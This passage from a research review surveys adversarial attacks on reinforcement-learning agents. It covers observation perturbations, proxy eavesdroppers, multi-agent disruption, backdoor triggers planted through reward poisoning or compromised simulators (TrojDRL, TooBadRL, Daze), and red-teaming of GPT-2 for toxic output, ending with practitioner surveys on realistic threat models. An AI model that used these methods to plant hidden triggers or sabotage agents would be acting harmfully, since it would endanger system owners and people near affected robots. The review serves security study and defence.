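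A surrogate trained from scratch reflects the task but not the particular victim. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour. The victims are controllers trained to earn reward without breaking a safety rule, such as a speed limit, and the attacker tries to make them break it. The attacker doesn't know the rule or the victim's parameters and never queries the victim, but it can practise in a matching environment that includes the task's rewards.

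The attacker first trains its own agent in that environment, along with a model that scores states. The model gives low scores to states typical of the recordings and high scores to states that only the attacker's agent visits, assuming the safe controller avoided them for a reason. The attacker penalises its agent for visiting high-scoring states, repeats the process once, and keeps the agent as its surrogate. The attacker also trains a third model on the recordings to predict the next observation.

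During the attack, the attacker searches for a small change to the current observation that would make the surrogate act in a way that leads to a high-scoring state. The victim receives only the final altered observation, so the attacker doesn't have to test many inputs on the victim.

In four simulated driving and flying tasks, the victims originally broke the safety rule on at most about one step per 300-step episode. Under the largest alterations shown for each task, they broke it on between 55 and 257 steps. In a fifth task, a driving simulator, violations rose from almost none to about 12 per episode while the reward barely changed, so an owner who monitored only the reward would have missed the attack.

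The attack did more damage than random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and alteration size. In 7 of those 12, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's estimates of future reward and safety cost. Recordings of a different controller for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim. A company that releases recordings of one safe controller might therefore expose other controllers to attack, including ones it didn't build.

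Fan and colleagues repeated the test on a small robot driving around an indoor track. They scored each run by the percentage of steps on which the robot exceeded a speed or turning limit or had already left the track. The table compares their attack with one that only tries to change the robot's action as much as possible.

| Attack on the robot | With the victim's gradients | With the surrogate's gradients |
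|---|---|---|
| Recorded-demonstration attack | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Largest change in action | 83.9% | 34.7% |

The score was 9.0% without an attack, and random noise made no noticeable difference. As in Breakout, how much an attack weakened without access to the victim depended on the method. The simpler attack lost more than half its effect. The other attack's score fell from 81.9% to 65.2%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.24), but five runs with the victim's gradients are too few to rule out a real loss.

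A separate network compressed each camera image into 128 numbers for the robot's policy, and the attacker altered those numbers along with two readings of the robot's motion. Fan and colleagues describe this as a compromised perception pipeline and did not try to attack through the camera. The attacker needed little knowledge of the victim's policy but had to be able to change data inside the robot's software.

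Some defences worked because they made the victim less sensitive, as the formula from Demontis and colleagues would predict. In one task, training the policy to respond similarly to slightly different observations reduced violations from 97 to 0.8 per episode. Even an attacker with the victim's gradients caused only 7.5. In another task, however, this defence halved the reward the controller earned when nobody was attacking it.

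### Eavesdroppers without the environment

The attackers of agents described so far could all practise in the victim's environment, but the attacker in Inkawhich and colleagues' snooping study can only intercept the victim's signals. It therefore trains a proxy, a model that learns a task related to the victim's, and computes gradients on the proxy.

| Threat model | What the attacker sees | What the proxy predicts |
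|---|---|---|
| S | States | The next frame |
| SR | States and rewards | The total discounted reward still to come |
| SA | States and actions | The victim's action |
| SRA | All three | Any of these, plus the best moments to attack |

The attacker alters each frame to move the proxy's prediction away from the original. The proxy that predicts actions is close to an ordinary surrogate. It is less obvious that the others should work, since a model that predicts the next frame is not trained to win or even to choose actions. Inkawhich and colleagues reasoned that it would still have to track the same objects as the victim. For example, if a paddle moves left between two frames, predicting the second frame requires anticipating the victim's decision to move left.

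The researchers tested DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and took two precautions that make the results more convincing. They gave the proxies a different architecture from the victims. They also trained the victims with random noise, after finding that small amounts badly disrupted ordinary Atari agents. Without this training, an attack might have seemed to transfer when any noise would have done the same damage.

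For comparison, the researchers gave another attacker full access to the game, where it trained a surrogate with the same design as the victim. The proxy that predicted actions did about as much damage as this surrogate in all four games. An attacker who can observe the victim's actions therefore gains little from having access to the environment.

Attacks built with the proxy that predicted reward generally needed larger alterations to do the same damage. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this proxy learned its task less well because rewards in these games are rare and erratic. It also attended to different things, focusing in Seaquest less on the agent's submarine and more on surrounding objects that might bring reward.

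Predicting the next frame generally worked less well than predicting actions or training a full surrogate, except in Breakout, where it roughly matched both. Nothing in Breakout moves independently of the player and the ball, so the next frame depends almost entirely on the victim's choice. Pong and Seaquest also have objects that move on their own, such as the opposing paddle and the fish. A robot in a busy street would be more like Seaquest. Even so, hiding the action signal gives limited protection when an observer can see the victim move.

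An attacker with all three signals can also make its alterations only when they matter, which makes the attack harder to notice. It predicts the frame that would follow each possible action, estimates the value of each frame, and attacks only if the values differ widely, as they do when the ball is about to reach the paddle. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as timing based on a full surrogate, because a surrogate has learned by trial and error which choices matter and the proxies are trained only on observations of one policy.

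An attack that refines each alteration over several steps worked no better than the one-step version. Mao and colleagues found the same with the commercial services. This is probably because a refined alteration fits the surrogate too closely and exploits quirks that the victim doesn't share.

The eavesdropper needs to watch the agent for a long time. The researchers recorded play in sets of 100,000 steps, trained the proxy on each set for 30 passes in batches of 64, and continued for 2.5 million training iterations. If an iteration is one batch, they recorded about 53 sets, or more than five million steps. They did not report how well a proxy trained on much less play would do.

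### Observations alone, or nothing at all

In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou attack teams of agents using as few as 1,000 recorded steps, or none. Their first attacker can read and alter the agents' observations but never sees actions or rewards, so it is in the same position as the S attacker. Their second attacker can add to the observations but cannot read them.

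Neither attacker has enough information to imitate a policy, so both try to disrupt the agreement between teammates. If two robots must catch a target together, making each see it in a slightly different place may be enough to stop them.

The first attack, called Misalign, trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. The attack then searches for small changes that make these predictions as wrong as possible. The network requires no knowledge of the agents' goals.

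The second attack, called Hadamard, adds a fixed pattern to each agent's observation. For example, if an observation has four numbers and each may change by at most ε, one agent gets (+ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) and another gets (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε). The products of the matching entries add up to zero, so the patterns are at right angles and push the two agents' observations in unrelated directions. The attacker needs to know only the number of agents, the length of an observation and the range of its values.

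The researchers tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six battles in the game StarCraft. They compared the two attacks with a white-box attack, with an attack that imitated the victims' policies, and with the most damaging of several kinds of random noise.

At least one of the two attacks matched or beat imitation in 6 of the 10 food-gathering tasks. In the warehouse, they came close to imitation in all but one task. In StarCraft, Misalign beat imitation at many sizes of alteration in all but one battle, and came very close to the white-box attack in two battles. Hadamard consistently beat random noise in the warehouse and food-gathering tasks, but was hardly better than noise in three of the StarCraft battles.

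Andam and colleagues also measured delay, since a team under attack may still finish its task but take longer. In one food-gathering task, Misalign made episodes almost four times as long. Smaller alterations sometimes had little effect, and in a few cases the agents finished slightly sooner.

These results are impressive for attackers who know so little, but the comparison with imitation somewhat overstates their advantage. The imitating attacker learned from only 5,000 steps, about a thousandth of what the proxies in the snooping study appear to have used. With more recordings, it might have outperformed the other attacks, while Misalign gained little from extra data. The attacks also exploit a weakness specific to teams, so they would not help someone attacking a single agent.

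### What the attacker can still change

The Hadamard attacker knows almost nothing about its victims, but in its basic form it can alter every agent's observations at every step. The attack was weaker when it targeted fewer agents, and choosing the best targets required the network from Misalign, so the attacker also had to be able to read observations. An attacker with less knowledge may therefore need more capability to compensate.

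Nearly all of these experiments assume that the attacker can alter observations. Andam and colleagues compare their first attacker to someone intercepting messages on a network and their second to someone faking GPS signals, but say they are not studying how an attacker would gain this ability. *SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on agents that control simulated bodies from images, separately counts how often the attacker uses the environment and how often it queries the victim. These counts are more informative than a single label such as "black-box", but neither measures how hard it is to intercept images between the camera and the policy.

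An attack doesn't become realistic just because the attacker knows less. Someone who can rewrite a robot's camera feed could also freeze it or replace it with old footage, without a surrogate model or gradients. Small, carefully chosen alterations are worth the effort mainly when a person or program is checking the feed, and none of these experiments included such a check.

### Opponents that cannot touch the victim's observations

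Some attackers influence a victim only by acting in the same environment. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), the attacker controls the victim's opponent in a two-player game. The attacker can play as often as it likes and see the victim's actions, but not the victim's parameters or activations. The victim's policy doesn't change, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and learn to beat it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers attacked Go programs the same way, with some extra access to the victim.

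In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much such an opponent gains from seeing inside the victim. They trained 20 agents to play a simulated football game, each controlling a team of 11, and then trained opponents against them for 50 million steps. The black-box opponents saw only the game. Of the others, some also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, some also saw the activations in the last layer of its network, and some saw all of these.

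Every kind of inside information helped. The opponents that saw the victim's activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box ones did after 50 million, and they finished with better results. Part of the advantage may come from knowing roughly what the victim is about to do, which an opponent can tell from the victim's action probabilities.

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes an intermediate approach for an attacker without this access. The attacker trains an opponent against the victim while also training a model to imitate the victim, and passes what the imitation model learns to the opponent. This resembles the snooping attacker that predicts actions, except that the recordings come from the attacker's own games.

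Casper and colleagues found a smaller benefit from reading the model's activations when they trained attackers to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce toxic text. Attackers that could read the activations learned faster, but the black-box attackers had caught up by the end of training. "Black-box" here meant only that the attackers could not read the activations. They could still alter them, which an outsider normally cannot do.

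In the football game, inside access would matter most to an attacker who could play only a limited number of games. Casper and colleagues expect such limits for systems that people reach through an interface the developer controls. If the developer allowed only 5 million steps, a black-box opponent would be much weaker than one that could see the activations. In most cases, though, only the developer's own staff could train the stronger opponent, to find weaknesses before someone else does.

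## Experiments on agents that are still learning: reward access and update timing

When the victim is still learning, the attacker's access to the reward and the timing of the victim's policy updates become important. Both matter little in attacks on agents that have finished learning.

### Four kinds of access to the reward

An attacker's access to the reward can take four forms:

- Knowing the reward function lets the attacker calculate the reward for any step, including steps the victim has never taken.
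- Seeing each reward tells the attacker only about the steps the victim does take.
- Changing rewards means altering the number before the victim learns from it.
- Some attackers have no access to the reward at all.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind read access and the third write access. An attacker can have one without the other. Someone who sends fake clicks to a recommender system changes its reward without knowing how the company weighs clicks against purchases. The attacker in the 2017 Pong experiment knew the reward function and saw every reward, but could not change the score.

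### Backdoors that rely on changing rewards

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into an agent. The agent behaves normally until it observes a cue, called a trigger, and then takes an action the attacker chose. The usual method changes both observations and rewards, but Foley and colleagues planted backdoors by changing observations alone.

Kiourti and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, described what they believed was the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning. They trained agents on six Atari games, using a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. When the patch appeared during training, they gave the agent a high reward for the target action and a low one for any other action. They kept these false rewards within the normal range to make the victim's owner less likely to notice. The attacker therefore needed to be able to change rewards, but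 the only thing it needed to know about them was their range.

The researchers compared a strong attacker with a weak one. The strong attacker represented a company that trains agents for other people, and could change the victim's actions, observations and rewards. The weak attacker represented someone who had tampered with the training environment, and could change only the observations and rewards. In Breakout, the patch that triggered the backdoor had to appear for an average of 24 consecutive frames before the strong attacker's victims lost a life, and 26 frames for the weak attacker's. A normal agent shown the same patch lasted 723 frames. Control over actions therefore added almost nothing. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents survived about as long as a normal one. The attack needed only about 20,000 altered states out of 80 million, or 0.025%.

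*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker more control and chooses the trigger more carefully. Once the victim has learned its task, the attacker finds which part of the observation most influences the victim's actions, and which value of that part pushes the victim hardest towards the target action. For the rest of training, the attacker occasionally inserts this trigger, sometimes forces the target action, and replaces the reward for that action with a large one, such as the highest reward seen so far. This attacker has to see rewards as well as change them.

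Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine control tasks. Agents trained with PPO took the target action in 87% to 100% of triggered states, depending on the task, while agents trained with A2C did so in 54% to 74%. The victim's learning algorithm therefore had a large effect on the attack's success rate, even though the attacker's powers stayed the same. Small differences between the reported figures mean little, because the paper's tables are sometimes inconsistent. In Acrobot, a task of swinging a jointed arm, the success rate against PPO is 94.8% in one table and 99.9% in another.

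Under the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the structure of the victim's network. But the attacker finds the best trigger value by calculating gradients through the victim's policy, which normally requires the network and its parameters. Li and colleagues also tried simpler ways of choosing the value, and scored each attack from 0 to 1 on a combination of attack success and normal performance. Across four tasks, values chosen with gradients scored between 0.97 and 1.00, the midpoint of the observed range scored between 0.71 and 0.90, and random values scored below 0.30. An attacker who knew which part of the observation to alter, and the range of values it normally takes, could therefore get much of the benefit without gradients.

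### Penalties that do not depend on the true reward

The threat model in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets the attacker see each reward, but the attack doesn't use this information, because its penalty for departing from the target policy depends only on the state and the action. When actions are continuous, such as the force of a motor, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the agent's action and the target action.

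The researchers tested this attack on a DQN variant learning to drive an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar, 240,000 training steps) and on the TD3 algorithm learning to make a simulated animal run (HalfCheetah, 600,000 steps). The victims mostly took the target actions or ones close to them when the penalty was large enough, but a very small penalty sometimes left their behavior almost unchanged. In the fixed-budget experiments, penalties could reach 3 in MountainCar and 50 in HalfCheetah, where ordinary rewards are larger.

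The researchers also tested a version that added a bonus for every target action as well as a penalty for every other action. This version had to alter every reward, so when the researchers limited the total amount of tampering, it reached the limit early. The true rewards that followed contradicted what the victim had learned. The penalty-only attack needs less tampering as the victim learns to comply. Even after that attack reached the limit, the victim rarely tried the penalized actions, so it was slow to discover that they were better.

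An attacker may still need some knowledge of the reward to produce the target policy. The experiments used random, medium and expert target policies, the last two of which came from training agents in the environment. That requires access to the environment and a reward to train on. An attacker with neither could write a simple target policy by hand, but would find it much harder to make the victim learn a skilled policy with one harmful habit.

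### False rewards for a model that has finished training

An in-context learner is a trained model that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards. Its parameters don't change, so an attacker can no longer poison its training, but false entries in the record can still mislead it. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies one such model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT).

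In the simplest experiment, the learner chose 500 times among five options with different average rewards, all between 0 and 1. The attacker saw every true reward and could change about 40% of them. The researchers trained a separate attacker for each problem, so each one could learn through practice which options gave the highest rewards. They set only a loose limit on the size of the changes. An attacker could lower the reward for the best option by about 3, far more than that option's average reward.

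The table shows each learner's regret, so higher numbers mean more damage. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard algorithms for this kind of problem.

| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Attack trained on this learner | Attacks trained on other learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 | 55.4 to 63.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 | 89.6 to 106.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 | 90.0 to 104.1 |
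| DPT trained to resist attacks | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 | 23.8 to 29.8 |

Against the first three learners, a trained attack did far more damage than random changes, but which learner the attacker had trained on made little difference. This is probably because making the best option look bad works on almost any learner. Knowing the learner was more useful in a small grid world, where the ordinary DPT scored 307 points without an attack. An attack trained on DPT lowered its score by 163 points, compared with 91 to 104 for attacks trained on other learners.

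### Controlling the simulator instead of the reward

Many developers train robots in a simulator that someone else wrote. The simulator receives an action and returns the next state, and the developer's own code calculates the reward. An attacker who controls only the simulator can neither see nor change rewards.

Rathbun and colleagues designed a backdoor attack, Daze, for this situation. The simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Random actions earn little reward in nearly any task that requires training, so the victim's own reward function penalizes the agent for ignoring the trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the task is.

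The researchers compared Daze with TrojDRL and with SleeperNets, a later backdoor attack that also changes rewards. The table shows how often PPO agents took the target action when they saw the trigger. The first three tasks involve simulated robots with continuous actions, and the last two are Atari games.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
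| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Daze showed the trigger on 1% of steps in the robot tasks and 0.3% in the games. Without the trigger, its victims performed about as well as unpoisoned agents. The robot results probably exaggerate Daze's advantage over the other two attacks, because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt those attacks to continuous actions themselves. In the games, Daze did only slightly worse than SleeperNets, although Daze had no access to rewards and SleeperNets had full access.

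The researchers also trained two policies in poisoned simulators and ran them on real robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into a collision at an intersection, and the other, which was delivering a ball, turned sharply, crashed and dropped it. In simulation, the two policies had taken the target action 92% and 93% of the time.

The Daze attacker controls what every action does during training but has no access to the reward. It must persuade the victim to use its simulator, and must later place the trigger where the trained agent will see it, but it doesn't have to break into the victim's computer. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the developer can inspect, though they warn that inspection could miss the attack.

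### An attacker who knows neither the learner nor the environment

*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) argues that it is unrealistic to assume an all-knowing attacker. Most earlier attacks on an agent's training environment required the attacker to know how the agent learns, how the environment responds to its actions, and how physical conditions such as friction affect that response. The paper notes that this information is usually private or unknown in real applications. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), extends the criticism to attackers who can alter an agent's rewards or its memory of past experience. Xu considers physical conditions the part of a system that outsiders are most likely to reach.

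The attacker in the 2022 paper can change only these conditions. It observes the victim's states and actions but doesn't use the victim's rewards. A neural network compresses these observations into a short numerical summary of the victim's behaviour and environment. A second network takes this summary and outputs the next change to the environment. The attacker aims to bring the victim's behaviour closer to the target while changing the environment as little as possible.

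In a grid of hilly terrain, the attacker changed the height of the ground to make the victim travel along the border instead of taking the best route. This attack did about as well as an earlier one that required full knowledge of the environment. In a spacecraft landing task, the attacker changed the wind, and DQN and PPO victims learned to hover near a flag instead of landing.

To make up for its missing knowledge, the attacker trained its strategy on a stand-in learner in the same kind of environment before attacking a victim. On the terrain task, this took between 300 and 800 practice episodes and about 23 hours of computing, compared with 19 hours for the attack with full knowledge. The environment was therefore unknown only in the sense that the attacker lacked its equations. Successful attacks also made large changes, altering between 40% and 54% of the terrain by the researchers'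 measure.

The researchers reasonably object to all-knowing attackers, but their own attacker isn't obviously more realistic. An attacker can find out the wind conditions when a drone trains outdoors but can't easily control them. The attack is more plausible in a simulator, where someone could change the wind setting, but an attacker who could do that would have much the same access as the one behind Daze.

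### Attacks that follow the victim's updates

The attackers that need the most access track the victim's parameters as they change. In the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker reads the victim's table of action values at every step. It works on one state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start, and uses false rewards to steer the victim to that state. A fixed attack can take exponentially longer because it has to wait for the victim to reach each state by chance.

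This attacker also needs to know the learning rate, α, which determines how far a new experience moves the victim's estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ + γ max Q(s', a'))

The attacker's change to the reward, δ, shifts the estimate by αδ, where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, the attacker must subtract 10 from the reward to lower the estimate by 1. An attacker who wrongly believes that α is 0.2 will subtract only 5 and lower the estimate by half as much as intended. Zhang and colleagues' proofs for fixed attacks assume a learning rate that falls towards zero during training. Once the rate reaches 0.01, the same shift requires a change of 100, which may exceed the attacker's limit. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate could keep subtracting until the victim's behaviour changes, but this would take longer. The calculation is also harder for a deep network,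 where a single update changes many estimates.

Some attackers don't need the victim's real parameters because they reproduce its updates themselves, as the black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues does. That attacker must know the victim's algorithm and where each batch of experience ends.

Sun and colleagues' attacker also chooses which updates to attack. For each batch, it calculates how much its tampering would change the victim's next policy, and attacks only if the effect ranks high among those calculated so far. Suppose it may attack 10 of 100 updates. At first, it attacks only when the effect ranks in the top 10%. If it has six attacks left after 60 updates, it lowers the standard to the top 15%, because it has only 40 updates left in which to use them. The attacker therefore also needs to know roughly how long training will last.

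When the attacker knew the victim's parameters, this method reduced rewards more than attacking randomly chosen updates in almost all tested combinations of task and algorithm. Both attackers altered the data in the same way, so the difference comes from which updates they attacked. Random changes to the reward at random times sometimes helped the victim learn.

Timing can also affect the access an attacker needs. SleeperNets alters the victim's stored experience after the outcomes are known, which, according to Rathbun and colleagues, often requires malware that can read and write the training computer's memory. Daze acts during each step, before the next outcome is known, but can do so from inside the simulator.

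### Attacks that mostly ignore the update schedule

TrojDRL, the 2023 penalty attack and Daze do not require the attacker to know when the victim updates. Each applies the same rule throughout the attack and relies on the victim eventually learning from the altered experience.

TooBadRL uses the victim's current policy to choose its trigger. Li and colleagues tried recalculating the best trigger value between 10 and 100 times during the rest of training, but this improved the attack's score by at most 0.002. Consulting the policy once was therefore enough, probably because the victim keeps learning to respond to the trigger even if its value is no longer ideal.

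Attackers gained much more from tracking the victim's progress when the victim had been prepared for a fixed attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues built an attacker that uses the victim's past choices to adjust its false rewards. It raised the regret of a DPT trained to resist fixed attacks from about 23 to 88. A DPT trained against adaptive attackers instead had a regret of only 37. Thompson sampling, which had no such training, had a regret of 94 under the fixed attack and 104 under the adaptive one, a difference well within the margin of error.

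### When to start an attack

Li and colleagues also tested when a backdoor attacker should begin. When the attack began at the start of training, the victim quickly learned to obey the trigger but never learned its proper task well. In Hopper, the victim's normal performance stayed near zero, so its owner would have noticed a problem. In most tasks, the attacker had to wait until 40% to 50% of training was complete to achieve both high attack success and good normal performance.

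An attacker may not know how long training will last, so TooBadRL uses the victim's scores to decide when to start the attack. It starts when a statistical test comparing recent scores with earlier ones no longer finds a significant improvement. This worked about as well as the best fixed delay, and changing the test's threshold made little difference. The attacker must be able to measure the victim's performance but doesn't need to know its training schedule.

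TrojDRL poisoned states at regular intervals throughout training without ruining normal performance, so starting an attack early doesn't always harm that performance. It altered only 0.025% of states, which may have been too few to interfere with ordinary learning. TooBadRL could be especially disruptive if started early, because it attacks more often when the victim responds poorly to the trigger, as it will at the beginning of training.

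### How the victim's update frequency affects an attack

The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that agents that update less often take longer to poison. In the landing task, their attacker changed the wind every 80 episodes. DQN victims learned the target behaviour within two rounds of changes (160 episodes) and PPO victims within three (240 episodes), but vanilla policy gradient victims needed ten (800 episodes). Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to update frequency, because DQN updates at every step and vanilla policy gradient updates once per episode. They saw the same pattern on the hilly terrain, where a victim that updated only at the end of each episode adopted the target route more slowly than two that updated at every step.

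This explanation is plausible, but the algorithms differ in other ways too. Poisoning the DQN may even have taken more updates, because it makes many updates in each episode. A better test would have used one algorithm and varied only how often it updated.

None of these experiments varied a target network's refresh period, the learning rate or the interval between retraining runs while keeping everything else the same, so they don't measure how much an attacker gains from knowing c, the refresh period that the 2017 threat model assumed an attacker could estimate. The 2023 penalty attack suggests that an attacker who can change rewards doesn't need to know c, since the attack worked on a DQN variant without using any information about refreshes. An attacker who can change only observations, as in 2017, might still benefit from knowing it.

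### The attacks compared

| Attack | Knowledge of reward | Knowledge of updates | Capability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiourti and colleagues, weak attacker | Normal range | None | Changes observations and rewards | Breakout agents lost a life after 26 triggered frames, against 723 for a normal agent |
| *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Rough scale | None | Changes rewards | Victims mostly took target actions if the penalty was large enough |
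| Li and colleagues | Sees each reward | Victim's progress; its policy at least once | Changes observations, actions and rewards | Target action in 87% to 100% of triggered states for PPO, 54% to 74% for A2C |
| Sasnauskas and colleagues | Sees each true reward | None for the fixed attack; past choices for the adaptive one | Changes about 40% of rewards | Fixed attack raised DPT's regret from 11.5 to 59.4 |
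| Rathbun and colleagues | None | None | Controls the simulator | Target action in 92% to nearly 100% of triggered states |
| Xu and colleagues | None | Victim's behaviour between rounds of changes | Changes terrain or wind | Target behaviour in the landing task after 2 to 10 rounds |
| Sun and colleagues | Sees each reward | Algorithm and batches; also parameters if white-box | Changes observations, actions or rewards in some updates | Well-chosen updates did more damage than random ones; the black-box version was weaker |
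| Zhang and colleagues | Knows the reward function | Action values and learning rate at every step | Changes rewards | Can be exponentially faster than a fixed attack |

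## Surveys of practice and the dispute over worst-case assumptions

In these experiments, researchers let the attackers alter observations, change rewards or control the simulator. To find out how often outsiders have similar access to real systems, researchers have to ask the people who build them.

### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work on AI in industry what third parties could see and do in one of their projects. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for machine-learning engineers. About half had models in production.

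The most common arrangement, which 32.8% of practitioners reported, was to let outsiders query the model and see its outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access to the training data, the inputs, the model or its outputs, and only 1.8% gave access to all four. A further 7.4% let outsiders submit inputs without seeing any result. These are shares of all 271 practitioners, a quarter of whom skipped at least one of the questions, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

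Grosse and colleagues checked how many projects met the conditions for evasion, which means misleading a trained model with altered inputs. White-box evasion requires access to both the model's parameters and its inputs, and only 4.1% of practitioners reported both. The figure was 34.6% when access to the parameters was not required, so an attack that works without them could apply to about eight times as many systems.

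Neither figure measures how many agents are open to observation attacks. Someone trying to fool a fraud detector submits their own transaction, so query access is enough to deliver the attack, but someone attacking a robot has to change what the robot perceives, and the survey has no question about that. For agents, the 34.6% is closer to the share of systems on which an attacker could practise.

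### Query limits and poisoned data

Grosse and colleagues compared the practitioners' query limits with the number of queries that published attacks needed, using earlier reviews of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model stealing.

| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
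| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| (No answer) | 19.1% | – | – |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and hardly any practitioners reported a limit in that range. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the mismatch matters less than it might seem. By these figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries would fit about 24% of systems, and one that needs 100 would fit about 29%. Cutting the number from 1,000 to 100 therefore gains only about five percentage points, while going well below 100 could gain up to 15 more.

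The metamodel of Oh and colleagues used 100 queries, which would be within the limits of that 29%, but it is much less accurate without the victim's output probabilities. Grosse and colleagues planned to ask whether systems reveal these probabilities, but dropped the question after pretests because it was too specific for a sample that included reinforcement learning.

Poisoning research also assumed that attackers had generous access to training data. In an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data and the other three altered more. Grosse and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10.7% of practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their training data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30% used no public data, and 20.4% used some, but for less than 10% of their training data.

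Part of this gap may come from the questionnaire. The printed answers jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a practitioner with 20% public data had no correct option. The share of public data also only roughly indicates how much an attacker could alter, since few attackers could tamper with all of it.

Some attacks on agents need far less tampering. In the backdoor attacks of Kiourti and colleagues and of Rathbun and colleagues, the trigger appeared in at most 1% of training steps. These agents learned from simulators and games rather than public datasets, so it matters more whose software a developer relies on. Of the practitioners surveyed, 88.8% used open-source code to develop their models and 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models. Both practices give outsiders a way to influence training without breaking into the company, though neither is unsafe in itself.

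### What the survey leaves out

None of the 43 questions concerns rewards, retraining or how often a model changes. One covers whether third parties can access the model's parameters, but none covers whether they know its architecture. The survey therefore gives no direct evidence about the three assumptions in the 2017 attack. Grosse and colleagues designed the questions to cover reinforcement learning, but they do not report results for agents separately. They did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and they finished recruiting before most of today's language-model agents existed.

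The answers also probably leave out leaks that practitioners hadn't noticed, and the analysis does not count what employees or customers could do. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be greater. They put the margin of error at about six percentage points, but that calculation suits a random sample better than a group of volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America.

Three more recent sources on agents cover users and researchers, so they don't update Grosse and colleagues' figures on what builders expose. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed UK users of conversational agents on topics including which other programs their agents could access. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviews 66 studies of agent security and maps how mature the evidence is for each threat. *Security of Deep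 Research Agents* (2026) reviews work on agents that search the web and write reports. Of the studies it covers, 55.9% used simulated or offline data and 32.4% used the real web.

### What attackers do when they have a choice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines what attackers do in practice. Several of the researchers worked at technology or security companies. Their first case study describes Facebook's spam detection system, which has four layers. The first three check for automated activity, illegitimate accounts and unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of deep-learning model that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response another time. Someone who had stolen the content model would still know only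 part of the system.

For the second case study, the researchers searched for adversarial examples among phishing pages. A security company's detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain during July 2022, and the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been adversarial. Most of these used simple tricks, such as blurring a logo or changing the style of a company's name, and none appeared to require gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that nobody can be certain from looking at a page whether it required them. The sample also excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because those would have received a confident "safe" rating and never reached the analysts.

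The third case study is a 2021 contest in which entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winning team of two made 320 queries and the third-placed entrant made 608, so the winners' attack took less effort by query count, a measure researchers often use. But the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished within 12 days, while the winners submitted their last entry on day 42. Elapsed time is also a rough measure, since the winners made their first submission only on day 31 and nobody recorded the hours they worked. Still, query counts clearly leave out much of the effort an attack takes.

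Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Nearly 80% tested a model on its own rather than as part of a larger system, and 27% did not mention cost. Most used images and only one used games, so the review provides little evidence about agents.

### Putting a price on attacks

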